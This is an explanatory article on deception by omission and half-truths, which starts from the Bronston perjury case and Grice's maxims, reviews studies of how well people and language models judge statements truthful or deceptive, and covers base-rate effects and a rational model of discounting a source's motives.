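# Can language models detect strategic omission and hedged testimony in source material?

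## How people mislead without lying

A person can deceive others without saying anything false. A witness might leave out the one fact that hurts their case, or a company might describe a bad year by reporting only its one good quarter. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have studied this kind of deception for decades, largely to learn how well people detect it. The same question now applies to language models because people ask them to summarise and assess source material such as witness statements, interview transcripts, company reports and research abstracts. If a model misses the deception, people who rely on its summary will be misled too.

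A well-known legal example is *Bronston v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1973. Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films around Europe and had 37 bank accounts in several countries in 1962. The company sought an arrangement with its creditors in 1964, and two years later Bronston answered questions under oath about its assets. When asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, he said no. When asked whether he ever had, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The questioner then moved on to ask about nominees.

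It was true that Bronston had no Swiss account on the day of the hearing and that the company had once had one in Zurich. But from October 1959 to June 1964 he had a personal account at a bank in Geneva, on which he drew cheques for more than $180,000. His answer omitted that account and implied that he had never had one. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote for a unanimous Court, explained in a footnote how the implication arises. Questioners expect answers to bear on their questions, and the company's Zurich account bears on a question about Bronston's own money only if the listener assumes he is denying that he had a personal account.

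A jury convicted Bronston of perjury. A divided appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that half of the truth can be a lie when a witness offers it in place of a proper answer. The Supreme Court reversed because the federal statute punishes witnesses who state what they do not believe, and Bronston believed his answer. Chief Justice Burger granted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably hear a denial, but in a courtroom the lawyer can ask another question, and it was the lawyer's job to notice the mismatch and do so. Burger also feared that the opposite rule would make honest witnesses answer for whatever a jury thought they had meant to suggest. The rule appears in *Perjury Cases*, a Department of Justice guide to such prosecutions, which explains that jurors consider whether the witness believed the answer and that an intention to mislead is not enough.

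Another of Burger's footnotes matters more for written evidence. He pointed out that fraud law is much harsher than perjury law on people who create false impressions with true statements, because they choose and arrange the statements themselves, whereas counsel and the judge largely control what a witness discloses. Readers of an annual report see only what its writers selected, and they have to notice omissions without being able to cross-examine anyone.

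### Four maxims and four ways to break them

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why a true answer can carry a false message. He held that conversation depends on an assumption that speakers are cooperating, and he divided cooperation into four maxims. *Grice’s Cooperation Principle and Conversational Maxims* reproduces their wording. The maxim of Quality is to say nothing that you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Relation is to be relevant. Manner is to avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and to be brief and orderly. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims and use that assumption to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

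Information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack published in 1992, holds that a deceptive message covertly breaks one or more of the maxims. A witness who says "I won't answer that" gives less information than the questioner needs, but this isn't deception under the theory because the witness withholds it openly and nobody comes away with a false belief.

Suppose a site manager bought a building inspector lunch and also gave the inspector $5,000 in cash. An investigator asks whether the manager gave the inspector anything. Each maxim offers the manager a different way to mislead:

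| Maxim broken | Form of deception | The manager's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Outright lie | "No, nothing." |
| Quantity | Strategic omission | "I bought lunch once." |
| Relation | Irrelevant answer | "We have a very strict policy on gifts." |
| Manner | Obscure wording | "There may have been courtesies of the kind customary on projects of that type." |

Only the first reply is false. The second is a strategic omission because the manager leaves out a relevant fact to make the investigator believe, or keep believing, something false. Real answers often combine the forms. Bronston's reply broke the maxim of Relation by describing his company's account instead of his own, and the maxim of Quantity by leaving out his personal account in Geneva.

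Whether an answer is an omission or a lie also depends on the question. The trial judge in Bronston's case gave the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day but, when asked how many times, says "five times". The judge treated this answer as technically true, since anyone who went in 50 times also went in five times. Burger doubted that it was even technically true. A number that answers "how many?" is wrong if it is far too low. Similarly, "I bought lunch once" is true as a reply to "did you give the inspector anything?" and close to a lie as a reply to "what did you give the inspector?" A reader who sees only the answer, quoted in a report, cannot tell which question was asked.

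How often people use each form is less settled. Information manipulation theory predicts that omission is the most common means of deception, according to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026). The first formal test of the theory's later version, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison and colleagues), was published only in February 2026. In data from two institutions, falsehoods were more frequent than obscure wording, which was more frequent than irrelevance. The more trouble a piece of information would cause people in context, the more likely they were to falsify it. The ranking does not include omission, so the prediction about omission remains open. Omissions are hard to count because the researcher has to know what the speaker knew and could have said.

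### True statements that mislead

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) named a technique that the Bronston case illustrates. Paltering is "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression." For example, a seller whose car has twice stalled on the motorway might steer a buyer away from the problem by saying, truthfully, that the car started every morning last winter. They distinguish this from lying by omission, which they treat as passive, as when the seller never mentions the stalling. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers said that palterers mislead knowingly, and that some of the team's studies suggested they feel less deceptive than liars do.

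A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The term is useful alongside "paltering" because it applies regardless of what the speaker knows or intends. The remark about winter mornings is a half-truth even if the seller has forgotten the stalling, but it is paltering only if the seller remembers.

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) defines deception about a proposition P as trying to make a listener believe P is true while believing it is false. The deception is explicit if the speaker's words contain P, and implicit if the speaker relies on the listener to infer P from the words and the context. In the paper's example of implicit deception, a woman answers "Where is Jim?" with "I saw him in the cafeteria", although she also saw him leave. Here P is "Jim may still be in the cafeteria", which she never states. A fact-checker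 who checks only her words will find nothing wrong, so catching the deception requires reconstructing P and testing it.

Three more terms describe features of the wording. Framing is a choice of wording, order or emphasis that makes facts point towards one conclusion, as when a company opens its report with record sales and puts the year's loss on page 40. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "As far as I recall, the valve was closed." If the valve was in fact open, the speaker has claimed only to remember it as closed. Evasion is a reply that does not give the requested information, as when a chairman who is asked whether the board knew about a leak says that safety has always been the board's first priority.

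### Missing, deliberate, and what to believe

Honest people do all of these things too. They forget, they hedge because they are unsure, and they answer the question they thought they heard. Burger wrote that even the most earnest witnesses, under pressure, often give answers that are not entirely responsive, because they misunderstand a question or read too much or too little into it. Bronston had a possible excuse, because the hearing was about his company's assets and "you" can mean a person or a firm. Burger thought that whether the question was ambiguous was "not free from doubt", and the Court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that the question was about personal accounts.

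Omission is an even weaker sign of intent to mislead than evasion, because the maxim of Quantity requires speakers to leave out details the listener doesn't need. An omission is suspicious when the missing fact mattered to the listener and the speaker knew both the fact and its importance, but a reader can't tell any of this from the words themselves.

Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed the research on the language of deceptive texts and found no stylistic trace of deception that holds across subjects. Some studies linked deception to heavy use of the first person and others to light use. Human observers can also be misled by their impressions of a speaker. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), so they may wrongly suspect an honest witness who fumbles.

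It helps to separate three questions about a piece of evidence: whether something is missing, whether the speaker left it out on purpose, and what the reader should now believe. Each requires different knowledge. To see that something is missing, a reader needs to know what a full answer would contain. In Bronston's case the transcript alone is enough, because it shows that he never answered the question about his own past accounts. To decide whether he left the answer out on purpose, a reader needs evidence about what he remembered, how he understood the question and what he stood to lose. Jurors thought they could decide this, but Burger thought they should not be guessing.

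The question of what to believe is in some ways the easiest of the three, because a careful reader can answer it without settling what the speaker intended. Bronston's reply gave the creditors no reason to conclude that he had never had a personal account in Switzerland. They should have recorded that he did not say, and planned to ask again or check with the banks. It is harder to judge how far his silence should count as evidence of a hidden account, which depends on what an honest witness would have volunteered.

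A reader can also get one of these right and another wrong. A language model might notice the gap in Bronston's reply and label it "evasive", yet still record the false belief by writing in its summary of the hearing that he denied ever having Swiss accounts. Another model might notice the gap and wrongly call the witness a liar. Most tests of deception detection reduce all of this to one verdict, honest or deceptive, so their scores need careful interpretation.

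### How to measure detection, and how well people do

In a standard experiment, some people tell lies and others tell the truth, and judges say which is which. Accuracy is the share of statements that a judge classifies correctly. It is easy to misread because it depends on both truth bias and discrimination. Truth bias is the share of statements that a judge calls truthful, whether or not they are. Discrimination is how well the judge separates honest statements from deceptive ones, apart from any general lean towards belief or doubt. A judge who believes everybody has a truth bias of 100% and no discrimination, yet is accurate 50% of the time when half the statements are lies and 95% of the time when one in twenty is a lie.

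To measure discrimination, researchers compare two rates. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. The false alarm rate is the share of honest statements that the judge calls lies. A judge who becomes more suspicious raises both, and only a judge who can tell the difference raises the first without the second. The usual index is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

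Here z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. When the rates are equal, d′ is zero and the judge does no better than chance. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% accuracy on an equal mix of truths and lies, for a judge with no bias toward either answer.

The standard figures for how well people detect lies come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges assessed strangers in real time, without special training or aids, and the typical statement lasted under a minute. On average they judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. In the terms above, they had a truth bias of about 57%, a false alarm rate of 39% and a mean d′ of 0.24. Group accuracy across the literature ranged from 31% to 73%. Language models have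 scored similarly on written statements. Markowitz and Levine report about 55% for four models tested in 2026, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

Bond and DePaulo also found that studies differed more in how suspicious their judges were than in how well they could tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more honest people; accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53 across studies. Readers can therefore learn very little from a claim that a human or machine judge "catches 80% of lies" unless they also know how often the judge disbelieves honest people.

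People who read transcripts told lies from truths about as well as people who heard the speaker or watched video with sound. People who watched silent video did worse. Few experiments used transcripts, but their results give no sign that a reader loses much by not seeing the witness's face, which is encouraging for models that read text.

The 54% figure is a limited benchmark because it measures how well people pick out lies from short statements when they cannot check facts or ask questions. They might be better or worse at noticing half-truths. The figure also comes mostly from experiments in which half the statements were lies, and the reliability of a verdict depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of statements in a population that are deceptive. Suppose a judge with the average human rates assesses 1,000 statements, of which 50 are deceptive. The judge will flag about 24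 of the 50 deceptive statements and about 370 of the 950 honest ones. Accuracy rises to roughly 60%, because most of the statements are honest and people judge honest statements better, but only about one accusation in sixteen is correct.

### Why people lean towards belief

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe one another unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, they don't even think of doubting. Levine considers this sensible because communication could hardly work if listeners vetted every sentence, and because most people are honest most of the time, so belief is usually correct. It does mean that listeners will occasionally believe a deceiver.

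Under the theory, several things can break the default: an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest-seeming manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from a third party. Even then, listeners conclude that someone is deceiving them only if the evidence crosses a threshold, and otherwise they may go back to believing the speaker. Levine doubts that watching or listening for telltale cues helps much. On his account, most everyday lies come to light later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what the speaker said. People in experiments detect lies slightly better than chance, which he attributes to a few people who are very bad at lying.

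If judges lean towards belief, their accuracy should rise in a straight line as the share of honest statements rises. Levine, Clare and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. The default itself is harder to observe directly, because an experimenter who asks "is this person lying?" has already raised the possibility. The truth bias in Bond and DePaulo's data therefore comes from people who were presumably no longer believing by default. Levine's theory implies that the bias is stronger outside the laboratory, where no experimenter asks the question.

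A rival explanation is that people call a statement true when it seems internally consistent. *The Source of the Truth Bias* tested whether the bias comes from quick, shallow processing. The amount of time available to judges did not explain why their bias declined, and a fourth experiment supported the consistency explanation. The two explanations differ on what happens in the listener's head, but they have similar implications for half-truths. A well-made half-truth is internally consistent and agrees with any fact the reader is likely to check. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect doubt unless the reader knows something of the speaker's motives or the missing fact.

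## Judging honesty from the words alone

In most tests of whether language models can spot deception, a model takes the place of the human judge, reading one statement at a time and labeling it "truthful" or "deceptive". It can't look anything up or question the speaker, and it isn't told the speaker's motives or any fact the speaker left out, so it has only the wording and its general knowledge. Its accuracy is typically compared with the 54% that people average on this task.

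The test is a poor match for half-truths because most of its deceptive statements are fabrications. It is still relevant to them because people who are hiding something may also talk differently about the things they don't hide. If so, a model could detect an omission without knowing what the speaker left out.

### Seven theories, 39,200 verdicts

In an experiment published in August 2026, Markowitz and Levine had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judge 700 statements. The statements came from five datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony, and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, for a total of 39,200 verdicts across the four models.

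The experiment used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The researchers built one library per theory, from 50 academic works in all, and asked the theorists they could reach to choose the works. The program retrieved six passages for each statement. The "baseline" prompt still described the theory's main principles but included no passages, so the comparison measures the effect of the passages alone. They did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. Truth bias fell slightly, from 59.7% to 57.0%.

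The choice of theory had a much larger effect. Three of the seven theories rely heavily on behaviour that a transcript doesn't record. Ekman's leakage approach is based on emotions that show involuntarily in the face, four-factor theory on signs of arousal and mental effort, and interpersonal deception theory on the way deceivers adjust to a listener. The other four suit text better. The "details and complications" approach predicts that honest accounts will be richer and messier, and the verifiability approach predicts that honest people will offer checkable details. Information manipulation theory is based on breaches of Grice's maxims, including omission, and truth-default theory holds that most people are honest.

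| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy | Truth bias | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.1% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 32.2% | 78.3% | 60.6% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 53.2% | 55.7% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
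| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 68.2% | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 58.9% | 40.1% | 41.7% |

Accuracy varied by eight percentage points depending on which theory the models were given, while truth bias, the tendency to judge statements truthful, varied by 56. The models judged nearly every statement truthful under truth-default theory but two in three deceptive under the verifiability approach. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the models used the theory as a rule for answering when the statement itself contained no useful evidence.

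A judge who answered "truthful" every time would have scored 59.4%, higher than the models did with any of the seven theories, because 416 of the 700 statements were honest. The last two columns of the table are more informative than accuracy. Models using truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy but flagged lies barely more often than honest statements. With the verifiability approach and with details and complications, they flagged lies 18 and 19 percentage points more often than honest statements. The theories may therefore have affected how well the models distinguished lies from honest statements somewhat more than the accuracy figures suggest.

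Information manipulation theory is the one centred on omission, and Markowitz and Levine thought it plausible that models could infer what a speaker had left out or obscured. Overall, though, the models using it flagged honest statements slightly more often than lies. That comparison is a little unfair to the theory, because many of the honest statements came from the cheating interviews, where these models disbelieved more than half of the honest students. They flagged 10% of the fake hotel reviews and 1% of the genuine ones. In the courtroom testimony, they flagged 65% of the deceptive statements and 41% of the honest ones, and for opinions about friends the figures were 26% and 23%. In the larger set of cheating interviews, they flagged honest students more often than liars, although only 18 students in that set had lied.

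The experiment shows that describing omission to a model is not enough to make it a better judge of honesty, but it does not show that models cannot detect omissions. The datasets label statements as honest or deceptive without recording whether the speaker left anything out, and a reader cannot tell from a stranger's opinion of a friend what a full account would contain.

### Personas, prompts and reasoning

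*The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), which Markowitz and Levine summarise in their later paper, tested whether giving a model a persona would improve its verdicts. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, judged recordings in the character of an FBI agent or an undergraduate, among others. The persona made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to truth bias. The model's judgements did vary with the material, leaning towards belief when people described their friends and strongly towards disbelief when students denied cheating.

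*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three prompts. The first asked whether the writer was lying, the second raised the possibility of deception more directly, and the third added that exactly half the texts were deceptive. In three pairs of models from the same companies, the reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had an average truth bias of 59%, against 71% for the others. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best. Under the second prompt it classified 74.5% of the reviews correctly and was about equally accurate on fake and genuine ones. GPT-4.1, the non-reasoning model paired with it, classified 55% correctly and called 93% of the reviews truthful.

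The pattern had exceptions. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was more inclined to believe reviews than its non-reasoning counterpart under every prompt. Another OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini, caught only 7% or 8% of the fakes until the researchers told it that half the reviews were deceptive, which raised the figure to 32%. Wording could also make a model label too many reviews deceptive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews truthful under the first prompt and 29% under the second, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%.

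Barkett and colleagues regard GPT-4.1's results as a failure and suggest that the model is sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree. But the prompts contained no opinion for it to agree with, and by the d′ index it told fake reviews from genuine ones about as well as o3 did, though o3 was much more inclined to call a review fake. Across the three prompts, GPT-4.1 flagged 16% of the fakes and only 2% of the genuine reviews (d′ ≈ 1.07), while o3 flagged 65% and 26% (d′ ≈ 1.03). The estimate for GPT-4.1 is rough because it rests on only six false alarms. Still, a lower truth bias need not mean better discrimination, and either kind of model could be preferable depending on how much harm a false accusation does.

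### Why scores depend on the dataset

A d′ above 1 is far better than the human average of 0.24, but much of the difference comes from testing on hotel reviews. Markowitz and Levine's models also reached 72% accuracy on reviews from this dataset using the verifiability approach. On opinions about friends, which were also split evenly between honest and deceptive statements, their models did not exceed 54% with any theory.

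Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found an even wider spread. They tested models on 121 clips of courtroom testimony, 320 descriptions of people the speakers liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews. Some models received a few labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Others were trained further on part of the dataset (fine-tuning) and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy from transcripts or written text alone, using the best few-shot setting for GPT-4o.

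| Model | Courtroom testimony | Opinions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |

RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, nearly matches the best result on the reviews, which suggests that the fakes are easy to recognise by their surface features. This may be because the dataset's creators took the genuine reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor but paid people to invent the fake ones. The two groups therefore differ in who wrote them, where and why, as well as in honesty, and a classifier can score well by learning any of these differences.

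Miah and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortcut. In one few-shot setting, a program chose as examples the ten labelled reviews most similar to the one being tested. When that review was fake, about seven of the ten examples were fake too, so their labels were a clue to the answer. The reviews have also been public since 2011 and were probably in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues accept this but believe the effect is negligible, though they did not test it.

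The courtroom scores have a different weakness. The dataset's labels come from trial outcomes, so a guilty verdict marks the defendant's testimony as deceptive. But juries make mistakes, and guilty people say many true things on the stand. An 80% score therefore measures agreement with verdict-based labels rather than the ability to recognise lies.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of honest and deceptive statements. In Markowitz and Levine's larger set of cheating interviews, 94 of the 112 students were honest. Models using truth-default theory believed 85% of the students and were 74% accurate, while models using the verifiability approach believed 22% and were 31% accurate. This difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from how readily the models accused people, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures could conclude that one theory was excellent for interviews and the other worse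 than guessing.

The reasons models give for their verdicts suggest which verbal cues they rely on. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1 had cited specific detail or the lack of it. The model called all 67 sparse reviews deceptive, though 13 were genuine, and all 19 detailed ones truthful, though seven were fake. Vagueness was a less reliable cue in the spoken opinions, where the model cited it 16 times, always as a sign of deception, and was wrong 11 times. One speaker said that friends had stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason" and never explained the reason, which is common in everyday speech. The models also treated "um" and "uh" as signs of lying, which would count against any nervous witness.

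Loconte, Festor and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the same problems across the field in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, a review of 289 reports from 25 years of research. They pooled results from 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on an even mix of truths and lies. Researchers had trained most of these classifiers on labelled examples, which helps explain why the figure is much higher than the 55% for models that only read a prompt.

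Methods that rely on hand-coded transcripts reach 70% or 71% accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75% under current research practices. Large language models did not exceed it. Adjusted for other differences between studies, the review's estimates are 78.7% for large language models and 79.9% for simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, though both adjusted figures run higher than the pooled average. Only 12 reports in that comparison used large language models, and the named examples, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, are well behind the best systems of December 2026. The ceiling describes past research, so a stronger model could still exceed it.

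The review's findings about method are harder to dismiss. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. More often, researchers told participants to lie or be honest and assumed that they complied. Reported accuracy was about six points higher in those cases. When researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, adjusted accuracy dropped from 81% to 76%. Nearly two-thirds of the reports studied fabrication, so even the best-run studies provide little evidence about people who mislead with true statements.

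### Whether the wording carries a signal at all

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) ask whether deception leaves any trace in writing once researchers remove such shortcuts. They define a text as deceptive if its author argues for a claim without believing it, whether or not the claim is true. In their first collection, German speakers had to argue persuasively for a claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then say whether they believed it. Someone who believed this myth therefore counted as honest when arguing for it and deceptive when arguing for the scientific view.

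Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so Velutharambath and colleagues tightened the design for two further collections, one in German and one in English. Each participant chose the statement they believed most strongly out of ten, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for it and one against. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. Each person wrote an honest and a deceptive text on the same topic, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising the writer or the subject.

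The researchers then measured dozens of features that earlier work had linked to lying, including length, pronouns, emotional words and variety of vocabulary. None correlated statistically significantly with deception in any of the three collections. Some did in four established English datasets, but the correlations were weak and inconsistent. For example, a standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in the two datasets of opinions and with deception in the other two.

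The models did no better. Velutharambath and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which combines how many texts of each kind a model finds with how often its labels are right. Random guessing on an even mix of honest and deceptive texts scores about 0.5. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored about 0.8 on one of the older opinion datasets and near chance on the new collections. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B peaked between 0.53 and 0.57 on the new collections, apart from one higher score that came from labeling every text deceptive. Prompting these models to reason step by step made them label more texts deceptive but did not reliably improve their scores. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no substantial improvement.

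Velutharambath and colleagues show that at least one kind of deception contains almost no cues that these models can use, and that success on older datasets is poor evidence of a general skill. Deception may still show in other kinds of writing. The texts in this study averaged four or five sentences, and the writers had little at stake. The writers were also arguing a case, with no event to remember or invent, which rules out one of the main differences that psychologists expect between true and false accounts. The researchers limit their claims to low-stakes writing.

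When the models were wrong, they often gave factual correctness as a reason to think the author honest. A half-truth is factually correct, so a model that reasons this way will tend to trust the statements a careful deceiver would choose.

### Lies made entirely of true statements

Psychologists have begun to study this kind of deceiver directly, using the term "omission lie" for deliberately leaving out what one wants to hide and reporting the rest accurately. *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 145 people followed a man around a city. He withdrew cash, went into a shopping centre where someone gave him a package, took a phone call in a park, and handed the package to a second person. The researchers then asked 42 participants to tell an interviewer everything, 52 to hide the meeting in the park, and 51 to hide both meetings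 and the visit to the shopping centre. The last two groups could be truthful about everything else.

The comparison covered only the parts of the route that all three groups could describe truthfully. Coders who didn't know who was lying counted six features of each account, such as sensory details, complications and excuses for not having seen something. The one feature that clearly distinguished the groups was "common knowledge details", which are generic remarks that anyone could make about such an event, such as "And then he walked into the direction of Victoria Park". People who were hiding something used more of them.

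The effect was large. People who hid one meeting differed from the honest group by 1.12 standard deviations, and those who hid more differed by 1.30. By the conversion Loconte and colleagues use, a judge could correctly classify 71% to 74% of people if half of them were hiding something. But the judge would need to know exactly how many generic remarks are too many. In this experiment, finding that threshold required a group of honest people who had followed the same man, which an investigator with a single witness would not have.

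Another reason for caution is that the differences were weaker than in earlier experiments on omission lies, which had also tended to find fewer complications in deceptive accounts. Vrij and colleagues also expected participants who were hiding something to say they had deliberately kept their stories simple, but these participants didn't report doing so. The researchers suggest that they may have concentrated on their body language and neglected what they were saying. If so, the cue might disappear in written statements, because writers have no body language to manage and can take as long as they like to add detail.

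No published experiment appears to have given interviews like these to a language model. None of the five datasets used by Markowitz and Levine or the three used by Miah and colleagues isolates omission. A test would be fairly easy to run with transcripts that psychologists already have. The main difficulty is that honest participants mention the meetings and the others don't, so a model given several full transcripts could find the omissions by comparing them. Researchers would have to cut the passages about the meetings from the honest accounts, as Vrij and colleagues did for their analysis, and check that the cuts didn't reveal which accounts were honest. Giving the model some honest accounts of the same route for comparison would also help show whether any failure came from missing the cue or from not having a baseline for what is normal.

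### When most people are honest

An organisation that screened witness statements or expense claims would probably find that few of them were deceptive, and a low base rate makes a model's accusations unreliable, just as it does a human judge's. The share of accusations that are correct is

correct share = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. Across all of Markowitz and Levine's verdicts, the models flagged about 45% of the lies and 39% of the honest statements. Suppose they assess 1,000 statements and 50 of them are lies. They will flag about 23 of the lies along with 371 honest statements, so about one accusation in seventeen is correct. That is almost exactly what the average human judge would achieve.

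A "truthful" verdict is equally uninformative. About 606 statements would pass, and 27 of them would be lies. That is 4.5%, only slightly below the 5% of statements that were deceptive before the screening.

Better judges improve on this, though less than their accuracy suggests. The next table applies the same calculation to results on hotel reviews, which are probably easier to judge than most real material. The calculation for the fine-tuned Llama model assumes equal accuracy on fake and genuine reviews.

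| Judge | Accuracy on an even mix | Lies flagged, of 50 | Honest statements flagged, of 950 | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, best prompt | 74.5% | 38 | 247 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1, average of three prompts | 57.2% | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 46 | 74 | 39% |

GPT-4.1 looks much worse than o3 on an even mix of lies and honest statements, but when lies are rare, the statements it flags are more than twice as likely to be lies. However, it misses 42 of the 50 lies. Even the fine-tuned model, which had the best score in these experiments on prompted or fine-tuned language models, would flag more honest people than liars. A model that catches three-quarters of the lies, as o3 did, would have to flag fewer than 4% of honest statements for at least half of its flags to be correct. With its best prompt, o3 flagged 26%.

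## Allowing for the source's motives

The models in these tests had to judge statements without knowing what the speaker stood to gain, which people seldom have to do. People believe an eyewitness more readily than a defendant, and a friend's recommendation more readily than an advert, because defendants and advertisers benefit from being believed whether or not they are telling the truth. Motivational vigilance means adjusting how much one believes a source based on its intentions and incentives. It is separate from judging the source's competence, meaning whether it knows the facts.

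Motive is a useful clue to half-truths because it doesn't depend on the wording. A careful house seller can make every sentence accurate and the whole story consistent, but a reader who knows they are selling the house still has a reason to doubt them. That reason applies to everything the seller says about the house, so it doesn't show which part is misleading.

### Working backwards from a recommendation

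In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) worked out how much a listener should allow for a speaker's motives. They started from the Rational Speech Acts framework, which turns Grice's idea of cooperation into probabilities, but dropped its assumption that the speaker is helpful. In the original framework, a listener asks why a helpful speaker chose these words and not others. For example, a dog owner says "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal" because the second statement, though also true, would leave open whether the pet was a dog or an elephant.

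In their model, the speaker considers what the listener will do after hearing each possible statement, and how good the result would be. "Good" is a weighted average of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The benevolence weight λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about their own reward, to 1, for a speaker who cares only about the listener's. Speakers are more likely to make statements with a higher joint reward, and a sensitivity β in the model's "softmax" rule sets how reliably they pick the better option. The listener then reasons backwards from the statement. If this speaker would probably have said the same thing about a bad product, the recommendation is weak evidence that the product is good. A listener who is unsure how benevolent the speaker is, or what the speaker earns, averages over the possibilities.

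In a simplified case, an adviser either recommends a product or stays silent. The listener thinks the product is equally likely to be good, which would gain them 10, or bad, which would cost them 10, and will buy it if the adviser recommends it. Let λ be 0.5, let β be 0.2, and let silence be worth 0. The chance of a recommendation is then

P(recommend) = e^(β × joint reward) ÷ (e^(β × joint reward) + 1)

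For an adviser with no commission, the joint reward is 5 if the product is good and −5 if it is bad. The adviser therefore recommends 73% of good products and 27% of bad ones, and a recommendation raises the listener's belief that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

A commission of 20 changes the joint reward to 15 for a good product and 5 for a bad one. The adviser now recommends 95% of good products and 73% of bad ones, so the listener's belief that the product is good rises only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.73) = 0.57. The adviser's knowledge and concern for the listener haven't changed, but the recommendation is weaker evidence because the adviser now recommends most products.

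The effect of the commission depends on how benevolent the adviser is:

| Benevolence weight (λ) | Belief after a recommendation, no commission | Belief after a recommendation, commission of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A wholly selfish adviser's recommendation is worthless at any price, and a wholly benevolent adviser's is worth the same with or without the commission.

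Oktar and colleagues tested these predictions on 77 adults in the United States. Participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They rated the card higher when the recommender was closer to them and lower as the bonus grew. The bonus also mattered less when participants thought the recommender cared about them. This interaction is the model's most distinctive prediction, but the observed effect was small.

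People were harsher than the model in that their ratings of the card could fall below neutral when a stranger recommended it, as though the recommendation counted against it. In the simplified case, a recommendation can't count against a card, because the adviser is never more likely to recommend a bad product than a good one. The participants' reaction would make sense if they suspected that bad cards pay advisers bigger bonuses.

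### Sixteen advisers and 300 adverts

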